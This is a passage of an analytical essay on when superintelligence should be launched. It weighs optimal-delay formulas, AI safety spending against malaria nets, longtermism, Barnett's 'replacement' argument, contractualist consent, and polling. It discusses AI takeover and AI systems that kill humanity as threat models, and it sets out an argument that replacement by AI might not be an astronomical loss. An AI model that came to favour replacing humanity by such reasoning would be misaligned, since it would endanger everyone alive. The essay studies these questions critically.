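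People also gave extinction risk much lower priority when they had to compare it with other issues. About 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction this century had a 5% chance, but said the chance would have to be 30% for it to deserve first place. So the public's attachment to humanity's future is better evidence that the danger is grave than that it should come before other causes.

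Another LessWrong commenter argued that behaviour shows even less concern, since people save little for distant descendants and have fewer and fewer children. This is weak evidence, because saving money for descendants doesn't protect humanity from extinction, and a couple who choose to have one child may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having children.

### How much longer would people wait?

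To see what these attachments do to the launch date, suppose that each living person values humanity's survival as much as K extra years of her own life, whether or not she lives to see it. The best time to launch is then when the remaining risk, p, has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + K × m₁ × r × e^(m₀t))

As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, r is the speed of safety progress and t is the delay in years. If K is zero, this is Bostrom's formula. The next table assumes that 1% of people die each year before the launch and that survivors live another 1,400 years on average.

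| Starting risk and yearly fall | K = 0 | K = 40 years | K = 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 20% | 1 year | 1.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.6 years | 8.9 years | 15.5 years |
| 20%, falling by 20% | 7.2 years | 7.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 50%, falling by 20% | 11.3 years | 11.5 years | 14.7 years |

The experiments suggest that K is closer to 40 than to 1,400. Someone who ranks humanity's future above 60% of present lives values it at 24 or more ordinary years per living person, which adds only weeks or months to the delay. Attachment to humanity's future adds several years only if people value it on the same scale as a life of 1,400 years. Many people may do so, because those who would refuse Haggstrom's gamble evidently don't think that 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40. If AI added only 20 years of life, a K of 40 would lengthen the delay from 8 years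 to 10.6, using Bostrom's figure for the death rate.

The commenter who raised the 97% objection found a much larger effect by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this moved the launch from 8 months to 11 years. But the method fixes how much life people give up, whether or not the extra safety is worth it to them. Here each person gives up 112 years to lower the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points, which makes sense only if she values humanity's survival at roughly 900 years of life, on top of her own chance of survival.

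Bostrom worries about the opposite problem, that the launch might never happen. If the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, each new cohort may postpone it again. Concern for the unborn could have the same effect, since there will always be more of them. The table suggests that this concern need not delay the launch forever, as long as research keeps lowering the risk. Even with K at 1,400 years, waiting eventually loses more lives than it saves.

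When waiting achieves nothing and the choice is between launching now and never, the same attachments can matter much more. The acceptable risk falls from 97% to 94% if K is 40 years, and to 49% if K is 1,400. But these attachments don't resolve the disagreement between people who think the danger is large and people who think it is tiny. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate, even someone who values humanity's survival as much as a 1,400-year life of her own should accept a delay of only about a year to eliminate it.

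## What do future people add to the case?

Surveys and thought experiments can show how much living people care about humanity's future, but people who don't exist yet might also matter for their own sake. Because there could be so many of them, counting their interests might make AI risk a higher priority than other causes, justify waiting much longer for advanced AI, or change our assessment of how bad an AI takeover would be.

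### AI safety or malaria prevention?

The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for the programmes that save the most lives per dollar. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the more than $1 billion it has directed to malaria prevention will save over 235,000 people, about one per $4,300. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates a cost per life saved of $3,500 to $5,500 for its four recommended programmes, and *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* implies about $4,100 for GiveWell's largest grant ever, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

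If only living people count, another $1 billion for AI safety has to lower the chance that everyone dies by at least 0.0029 percentage points, or about 1 in 35,000, to match malaria prevention. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 235,000 of them. (At the usual round figure of $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people, and the threshold falls to 0.0024 points.) Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would have to believe that the money removes about 1/3,500 of that risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to remove about 1/130.

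Governments can justify spending on much smaller reductions in risk. If the United States values each life at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it saves 100 Americans, which takes a cut in risk of about 0.00003 percentage points. That is a hundredth of the cut the donor needs, although Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions narrow the gap to about twentyfold. The gap exists because governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether Americans would rather have the safety or the money, and Americans are rich enough to pay a lot for their own safety. A donor who counts everyone equally looks for where money saves the most lives, which is usually where people are too poor to buy protection for themselves.

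Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* put the cost of saving a present life through AI safety at $375, against $4,500 for global health. The $375 came from an old estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed this spending would have to last 30 years, and that the 1% was a share of the 10% risk Ord estimated. On those assumptions, $3 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves eight million people in expectation.

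AI safety is twelve times cheaper on these figures, but Lifland called the two roughly equal because he thought his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. For engineered pandemics, for example, a published estimate implied a cost of $104,000 per life, and he lowered it to $1,000, partly because its authors had called the estimate conservative. The evidence for malaria nets is far better. GiveWell checked their effect in the Congo by comparing child deaths on either side of province borders where only one side had recently received nets, and nobody can run a similar comparison for AI safety research.

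Lifland's post also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general. A commenter pointed out that this range came from a proposed funding threshold. It described what funders should be willing to pay, and did not show that anyone could save lives at that price.

Another commenter expected sharply diminishing returns. Removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but removing the next might cost over $100 billion. At GiveWell's current prices, malaria prevention saves more lives per dollar once a percentage point costs more than about $350 billion. This commenter concluded that putting existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. A third reader, who had worked on several cost-effectiveness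 models, reported that AI safety was more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities on present lives alone, but only for about the first $3 billion spent.

The $375 estimate is also based on a catastrophe killing eight billion people who are alive today. Over a century, as another reply noted, people born later will gradually replace them, and those who remain will have fewer years left. Suppose that today's people have between zero and 80 years left, or 40 on average, and that the danger is spread evenly over the next 75 years. A catastrophe would then take an average of about 14 years from each of them, counting those who had already died as losing nothing. A small child saved from malaria might gain 60 years. Measured in years of life, AI safety's advantage falls from twelvefold to about threefold. If the danger is concentrated in the next 20 years, the advantage is about sixfold, so how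 much priority AI safety deserves depends partly on how soon the danger comes.

A strict presentist has to discount the malaria figures too. The nets in the Congo grant are for use from 2027 through 2029, and many of the small children who will sleep under them have not been born yet.

Scott Alexander, whose essay Lifland had criticised, doubted that such calculations could settle anything. He said his concern for the future came down to the intuition that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland replied that if this is a large part of why advocates care so much about existential risk, they should say so when they recruit people to work on it. That seems right, since a recruit who cares only about present lives might do as much good by working on malaria.

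Large funders can support more than one cause. Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety work, recently raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it called this a one-off surge. Malaria prevention also has diminishing returns, and the Congo grant already includes provinces close to GiveWell's funding threshold. A donor who counts only living people can therefore reasonably fund the most promising AI safety projects first, but has no clear reason to put AI ahead of malaria once those projects have enough money.

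### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's figure of more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay assumes that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. If computers can run human minds, the figure rises to 10²⁹. These losses are a reason for speed, but a stronger reason to prevent extinction, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a very long delay uses up only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, which is why he thought that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay that long.

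If only living people count, the same cut in risk is worth a delay of about 16 months, rather than ten million years. The larger figure is the longest delay that this cut would justify, so it doesn't imply that longtermists should wait almost forever. Nobody should keep waiting once research has removed nearly all of the risk.

To find the best delay for a longtermist, suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would end the danger from pandemics and nuclear war. Ord put those two dangers at about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000 over a century, which comes to about 3.4%, or h = 0.034% a year. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk from AI has fallen to

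p = h / (r + h)

where r is again the speed of safety progress. At that point, another year of research would lower the AI risk by only as much as the other dangers would add. The next table compares this rule with Bostrom's formula for living people, using death rates of 0.76% to 1% a year.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Best delay for living people | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
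| 5%, falling by 20% | 1 to 2.3 years | 16 years |
| 20%, falling by 20% | 7.2 to 8.5 years | 22 years |
| 50%, falling by 20% | 11.3 to 12.6 years | 26 years |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.6 to 11.3 years | 39 years |
| 20%, falling by 1% | no delay | about 180 years |

In the first four rows, the longtermist waits only 13 to 31 years longer, even though astronomical numbers of lives are at stake. Research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, so at 20% a year it takes about 21 years to cut the risk by 99%. Even if nothing else threatened humanity and the future lasted a billion years, the best delay in the second row would be about 80 years. The two outlooks differ most when safety research is slow, because living people then gain too little from waiting, while a longtermist would still wait for generations.

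Even a longtermist should launch while some risk remains, about 3% in the last row of the table. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company that had judged its system too dangerous to launch might use a new technique to bring the risk just below its own limit, then launch even though the risk is still too high for humanity.

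A ten-year delay in building AI far beyond human ability can be justified without astronomical stakes. At current death rates, roughly 8% of people now alive would die during the wait, so the delay benefits living people if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of research lowers it by a tenth of its current level, ten years lower it by 13 points. Some people who are very worried about AI think a delay of about this length would probably make sense even for someone who ignores future people. They would use the time to put weaker AI systems to work under close control, which might also reduce deaths from disease.

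Others object to any rule that permits a 1% risk of extinction to avoid a year's wait. If society made that trade every year, humanity would probably be extinct within a century. The objection would be decisive if such choices recurred, but the launch of superintelligence may well be the only one. Counting even a short stretch of the future also makes delay easier to justify. If humanity would otherwise last just 1,000 years, and each of those years matters equally whoever is alive in it, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of waiting.

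Living people could conceivably have astronomical stakes too. Near the end of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggests at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to share in the settlement of space. If extra centuries of life and mental powers do not lose value as they accumulate, even that chance could be worth an enormous amount to them. But they could lose that future to old age as well as to a catastrophe, so Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian should put more emphasis on speed than someone who wants to maximise total well-being. Astronomical stakes therefore favour long delays only if they belong to people who can be born after the delay.

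### If AI takes humanity's place

Everything so far assumes that extinction would leave the future empty. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that this assumption fits an asteroid better than an AI takeover. A large enough asteroid might leave Earth without complex life, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build their own civilisation, which might settle the galaxy in our place. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he thinks it would not be an astronomical loss, because intelligence from Earth would still have a future.

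If he is right, the case for caution depends on living people, who also lose from delay. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point because, by his estimate, nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At current death rates the number would be about 650 million, but counting only living people still supports both of his conclusions.

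Barnett favours accelerating AI because he thinks that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. This is true of technologies whose failures kill a few people at a time, but nobody can fix a failure that has already killed everyone. The commenter titotal also noted that society finds it harder to adapt when change is very quick. Learning from experience is therefore a reason to release AI gradually, but not a reason to speed up its development.

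The replacement argument is separate from these claims about risk. It changes F in the earlier formula to the value of the human future minus the value of the AI future that would replace it. If the two futures are equally good, F is zero and only L, the loss to living people, remains. If the AI future would be worthless, F is the full value of the human future.

David Denkenberger replied that the two futures are extremely unlikely to be worth exactly the same. When 10²³ lives are at stake, a difference of one part in a billion amounts to 10¹⁴ lives, or about 12,000 times the present population. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone the loss of human control, so the difference would not last for billions of years. Denkenberger accepted that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping it would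 leave the stakes astronomical.

The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two futures would be better. If AI lives would be better than ours, F is negative, and someone who cares only about total well-being has a reason to welcome the takeover. Counting future people can weaken the case for caution as well as strengthen it. Most people would find it monstrous to let eight billion people die so that better minds could replace them, mainly because of what the victims would lose.

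Whether AI lives would be good depends partly on whether AI systems would be conscious. Bostrom has warned of a "Disneyland without children", a rich civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this worry wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce minds that matter. But even if machines can be conscious, the ones that replace us might not have good lives. Dylan Richardson replied that their minds might be far stranger than ours, perhaps with only brief episodes of experience, or with agony that stops only when humans approve of their work. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, feared that a hostile AI might fill the future with suffering.

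Another defense of replacement by AI is that every generation dies and leaves the world to others. But our children share our biology and much of our culture, so they will probably value many of the things we do. AI systems trained on human writing might also share some of our values, but if they killed everyone, that would be strong evidence that they lacked at least one important value.

AI could also cause extinction without leaving any successors. Toby Tremlett gave the example of people using AI to develop a bioweapon before AI systems can maintain themselves. With nobody to run the power plants, the AI would stop working too. Tremlett thought extinction by this route unlikely, but it would leave the future as empty as extinction by asteroid would, so the usual longtermist argument applies in full.

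Barnett also argues that nobody can predict whether delaying AI would permanently improve the far future. Guthmann objects that Barnett cannot claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. The objection is partly unfair, because medical progress over the next few decades is easier to predict than events over billions of years. But Barnett's view that AI would soon save hundreds of millions of lives is a bold forecast about an unprecedented technology, and it deserves the same scrutiny as forecasts of catastrophe.

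### How much future is there to save?

Even if human extinction would leave the future empty, the loss might be much smaller than Bostrom's numbers imply. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) assumes for the sake of argument that we should maximise total well-being, and still finds that longtermists often exaggerate the value of reducing risk.

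The first mistake concerns the period over which the risk is reduced. Bostrom's example, in which a tiny cut in risk is worth a hundred million lives, counts 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. Those people will exist only if humanity survives for another billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. We may be able to lower it, but we have little control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

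The second mistake is to ignore the other dangers humanity will face. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries on average after surviving this one. With ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives, or about five times the present population. A high risk is therefore a reason to doubt the longtermist argument, because it shortens the future we would save.

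Thorstad tests this on a well-known estimate that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable version of the original estimate, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. With a background risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending lowers the risk only in its own century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100, even without counting their long-term benefits.

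The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large. Thorstad says standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. Digital minds could make it much larger, but then the argument depends on how many there would be and whether they count as part of humanity's future.

Longtermists can avoid most of the second problem if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. AI could bring it down, since *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that an aligned system could help avert wars and counter new bioweapons. The astronomical case for AI safety then depends on the strong empirical claim that humanity will be safe for a very long time if it survives the arrival of superintelligence.

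The next table applies these ideas to the comparison with malaria. The last column shows how much $1 billion must reduce the risk of extinction to do as much good as saving 235,000 people. All rows assume an empty future after extinction, and the second and third also assume ten billion lives per century.

| Whose lives count | Total compared with living people alone | Cut needed from $1 billion |
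|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 1 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Future people too, 20% risk per century | 6 times | 1 in 200,000 |
| Future people too, 1% risk per century | about 120 times | 1 in 4 million |
| Future people too, 10¹⁴ lives to come | about 12,000 times | 1 in 430 million |

The figure in the third row exceeds the 10 to 100 times that the commenter on Lifland's post thought necessary to put existential risk first. So counting future people can give AI safety priority even without assuming a galactic civilisation, provided later centuries are fairly safe.

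Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines whether we can predictably affect the far future. He notes that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and that hardly anyone has successfully predicted events even centuries ahead. Putting the world in a better state also improves the far future only if that state lasts and the worse state would have lasted without the intervention. Preventing extinction clearly avoids a lasting worse state, because a species that dies out does not come back. It is harder to ensure that the better state lasts, since later disasters could destroy a civilisation that survives AI.

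Tarsney builds two models, one where humanity spreads through space and one where it stays on Earth with a stable population. He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust despite these doubts if we simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, longtermism's advantage over helping people now comes mainly from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Denkenberger's one-in-a-billion chance of lasting human control is an extreme example. Someone who refuses to base decisions on such chances can still accept the second row of the table, where an AI safety programme needs to achieve only about a sixth as much as it would if only living people counted.

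## Does exposing people to this risk without their consent wrong them?

The arguments so far depend on adding up gains and losses across people. A person can also object to being put in danger by someone else, whatever the total. If a company builds an AI system that might kill everyone, each of us can ask what entitles the company to take that chance with our lives. This objection concerns living people, so it could support caution without any premise about the distant future.

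### What people could reasonably reject

Contractualism is a moral theory built around objections of this kind. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Curran describes two limits on these objections in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. First, people can complain only about what a principle does to them personally, so nobody can complain that the world contains too little well-being. Second, different people's complaints can't be added together. If we can either spare a hundred people a headache or save one person's life, we compare the death with each headache separately, and the death always counts for more.

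Risk complicates this, because we can judge a complaint by the person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by the harm that results (ex post). Curran imagines a disease that will kill exactly one unknown person in a group of a million. A pill would save that person but make everyone nauseous for a while. The nausea is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million chance of death, so ex ante they all have a complaint against the pill. Ex post, one person's death outweighs any single person's nausea, so they should all take it.

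Both methods give the same answer for a disaster that kills either everyone or no one. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Ex ante, each of us faces a 5% chance of death. Ex post, there are eight billion possible deaths to complain of, but Curran would discount each complaint by 95%, because the launch has only a 5% chance of causing that death. Either way, every living person can object to a 5% chance of being killed.

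### Why future people have weaker complaints

Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people can complain just as we can. She still finds their complaints extremely weak, because we have so little control over the distant future that almost nothing we do improves any one person's prospects by much. To show why their large number doesn't strengthen their complaints, she imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a man, Arthur, who already has it. Treating the group would save 5,000 people in expectation, but a contractualist who judges complaints ex ante would treat Arthur, because his near-certain death outweighs any other individual's 0.005% risk.

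However, Curran also assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do. Her argument therefore fits lasting harms, such as an AI system locking in bad values, better than it fits extinction. A 5% chance of extinction would take away five percentage points of every later person's chance of living, which is not tiny. To disregard that loss, a contractualist must also hold that people who never exist have no complaint.

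In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, which both concern people who exist. On this view, extinction would wrong nobody if it happened because everyone freely and happily chose to have no children.

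Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that this conclusion depends on assuming we owe no justification to people who could exist but never will. They are right, but the assumption is hard to give up. Without it, a couple who decide against a fourth child would have to justify their decision to the child they never had.

Johann Frick thinks extinction would be a loss even if the unborn have no complaint. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it matters for its own sake, much as a natural wonder or a great work of art might. He thinks the right response to something with such value is to keep it going. Scheffler's argument depends on how much living people care about humanity's future, but Frick thinks humanity would be worth preserving even if nobody cared.

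His view gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't grow with the number of future lives, so it avoids the astronomical sums. But no person could make this reason their own complaint, and it is hard to say how many deaths from delay humanity's survival would outweigh. It is also unclear whether what has to survive is our species, which nothing could replace, or reasoning, science and art, some of which AI successors might carry on. In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns notes that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement.

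### The cost of refusing to add

Because contractualists compare complaints one at a time, their view can conflict with common moral judgments. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 people in expectation, but the money could instead save Donald, who is certain to die without treatment. Most of us think the government should fund the project, but Donald has by far the strongest individual complaint, so contractualism favors saving him.

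Curran admits that this result is hard to accept. She suggests that governments can justify a whole programme against natural disasters because, over many years, it will almost certainly save somebody. Engineers also know that measures like earthquake-resistant buildings work when a disaster happens. Neither point does much to justify AI safety research, since there may be only one catastrophe to prevent and nobody knows which research would prevent it.

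The same reasoning counts against giving AI safety priority over other causes. On GiveWell's figures, spending $1 billion on malaria prevention saves about 235,000 people. If protecting one child costs $10, the money protects 100 million children and lowers each child's risk of death by about 1 in 430. An AI programme that saves as many people in expectation lowers everyone's risk by only 1 in 35,000. Each child therefore has a stronger claim to the money, even if the AI programme would save ten times as many lives. Under contractualism, people can object strongly to a company that exposes them to a 5% chance of death, but they have only a weak claim to have money spent on reducing that chance slightly.

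### Häggström's taxi

Contractualists ask what people could reasonably reject, whereas Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is concerned with what they have actually agreed to. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. Any sensible passenger would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

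Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He accepts that a new model could do far more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early. But the taxi put four lives at risk and the model would put eight billion at risk, nobody could reliably estimate the probability, and the driver had at least asked. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the world survived, but that doesn't show the decision was right. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered people. Still, 1% was probably far too high an estimate of the risk from that one release. The comparison works better for a system that could overpower us.

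Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and Häggström asks whether AI companies need the same from everybody. He cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person can veto a project that affects billions, no such project will go ahead. If they can't, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the process informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

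The 2025 paper doesn't specify a majority. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström writes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he might find "a bit much". He calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence, but doesn't give a percentage.

If 60% of the world agreed to the risk from AI, about 3.3 billion people would still face it without having agreed. We usually think a fair vote binds the losing side, partly because the losers can campaign to reverse the decision later, but nobody can reverse extinction. A global vote would be fairer than leaving the choice to a few executives, but a majority's agreement would not amount to consent from each person at risk.

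### Where is the line?

Ordinary life would be impossible if we needed permission for every risk we impose. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. He wouldn't object to a new model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He takes that very seriously, but he won't declare the risk forbidden on that basis because he distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

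The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance that it causes extinction is below 2%, since AI might also save us from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

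A single number also leaves out why we accept most everyday risks. Drivers endanger one another and pedestrians, but nearly everybody benefits from roads, and a ban on driving would harm almost everyone more than the danger does. Nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows careful driving, at least if we judge complaints ex ante. Ex post, the 40,000 Americans who die on the roads each year have a much stronger complaint than anyone who would have to give up driving. How much risk people must accept from one another therefore depends on what each of them would lose if nobody could impose it.

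### Can benefits to the same people make up for the risk?

By that standard, AI companies have a possible defence. A factory that poisons a river harms its neighbours to benefit its customers, but superintelligence might give long lives to the same people it endangers. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching it improves the average person's prospects compared with never launching, even if there is a considerable risk that it kills everyone. If launching improved every person's prospects, it might seem that nobody would have a valid complaint.

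But Curran counts a person as having a complaint if she would do better under another available option, and one option is to launch later. The next table shows each person's chance of missing the long life, either because the launch kills her or because she dies waiting for it. It uses the example in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, together with typical American death rates.

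| Launch date | Risk at launch | 20-year-old misses out | 80-year-old misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| In 4 years | 8% | 9% | 28% |
| In 8 years | 3% | 4% | 47% |

The 20-year-old can reasonably object to an immediate launch, even though it is better than never launching, because waiting eight years would lower her chance of missing out by 16 percentage points.

Consent also matters apart from people's interests. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him even if the operation was his best chance. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery therefore counts against a launch that nobody has agreed to. A heart patient can also refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, whereas nobody could opt out of a failed launch.

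### The complaint of the old and the sick

The table shows that old people have a strong complaint too. In this example, an eight-year wait is close to the best delay for the average person, but it raises the 80-year-old's chance of missing out by 27 percentage points and helps the 20-year-old by only 16. A contractualist who wanted to minimise the largest complaint would wait a little under four years. So comparing complaints one by one can favour an earlier launch than averaging does.

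These figures assume that treatments arrive as soon as the launch succeeds. If they took 20 years, an 80-year-old would have less than a 5% chance of living to receive them even with an immediate launch, so she would lose little from a delay. But people in their sixties would then have the complaint instead, because they have a fair chance of living another 20 years and a much smaller chance of living another 28.

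A better reply is that killing someone is different from failing to rescue her. Someone who dies of heart failure during a pause dies of a disease that nobody gave her, while a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. A dying patient has a strong claim to help, but not to an experimental treatment that might start a pandemic. A ban does also stop companies that want to help, but the police may stop people from helping in ways that endanger others, such as a driver who is rushing a patient to hospital along a crowded pavement.

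The old and the sick have not consented to a delay either, and they can fairly demand that it last no longer than safety requires. Their complaint grows stronger as the risk falls. If a launch were about as dangerous as a year of ordinary traffic, young people would have little justification for making them wait. But if the risk is several per cent, people who might be killed seem to have a stronger complaint than people who might be saved sooner. This does not settle how far a state may go in enforcing a delay.

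### What people say about superintelligence

Pollsters have recently begun to ask the public whether anyone should build such systems. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Participants read short descriptions of the key terms before they answered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used opt-in online panels, which may not represent the public well. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

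AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has a better sample, from NORC's probability-based panel, but its question was about speed, not superintelligence. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concerns the pace of development. All five polls covered only Americans.

| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
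| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it | 82% yes, 8% no |
| Bryson Gillette (via Mousicos), September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
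| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems | 30% stop until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

People's answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, the ban won 63% to 17%, but it lost 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. An agree-or-disagree question that offers no alternative, like the one that produced the 82%, probably makes people's views look firmer than they are.

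Most Americans don't seem to oppose AI in principle. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. But the progressive news site Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in another poll backed a bill that would pause AI development until there are guardrails and ban superintelligence completely.

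Even a favourable poll would not be consent. Someone who tells a pollster that heart surgery is a good idea has not agreed to have it. Consent is a decision to permit something, made by people who know what they are accepting and can refuse. A poll measures opinions, often formed on the spot, and it binds nobody. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, so they couldn't make up Häggström's global majority even if they all agreed.

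Polls are much better evidence that consent is missing. If 58% of American voters oppose building superintelligence, companies can't claim that the public has accepted the risk, even if the exact percentage is unreliable. But most of the objections are conditional, so they support requiring proof of safety more than they support a permanent ban. People also may not want to decide the matter by popular vote. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, followed very closely by national government agencies.

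## When does danger to living people justify coercion?

A law that requires AI companies to prove their systems are safe before building them threatens people with fines or prison for work they may honestly think is harmless. Those people can fairly ask for a justification, and the fact that many Americans want such proof doesn't settle whether a government may force companies to provide it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. Preventing harm to others isn't enough to justify force, since even careful driving endangers other people. Before a state uses force, it should have adequate evidence of the danger and good reason to think that force is necessary. The burden should be proportionate to the harm it prevents and no heavier than necessary. The restriction should expire unless someone reviews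 and renews it, and whoever imposes it should be accountable for the decision. None of these conditions refers to future people.

### What quarantine law requires

Quarantine is a useful precedent because it restricts people who have done nothing wrong. American federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require officials to explain the facts behind their "reasonable belief" that a person has a dangerous disease and could spread it between states. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the public health agency CDC must reassess a quarantine order within 72 hours. The official who issued the order may not take part, and CDC must consider whether a less restrictive measure would work. The detained person can ask for a medical review and call witnesses. When CDC revised the rules, it added a right to counsel and guarantees of food, treatment and a means of communication.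 In *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), CDC says it will seek to use the least restrictive means necessary.

Advanced AI easily meets the condition of harm to others. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk. They conclude that she should also get a share of the benefits. Sharing the benefits would make the risk fairer, but it doesn't replace prevention, because nobody could compensate her if a launch killed her.

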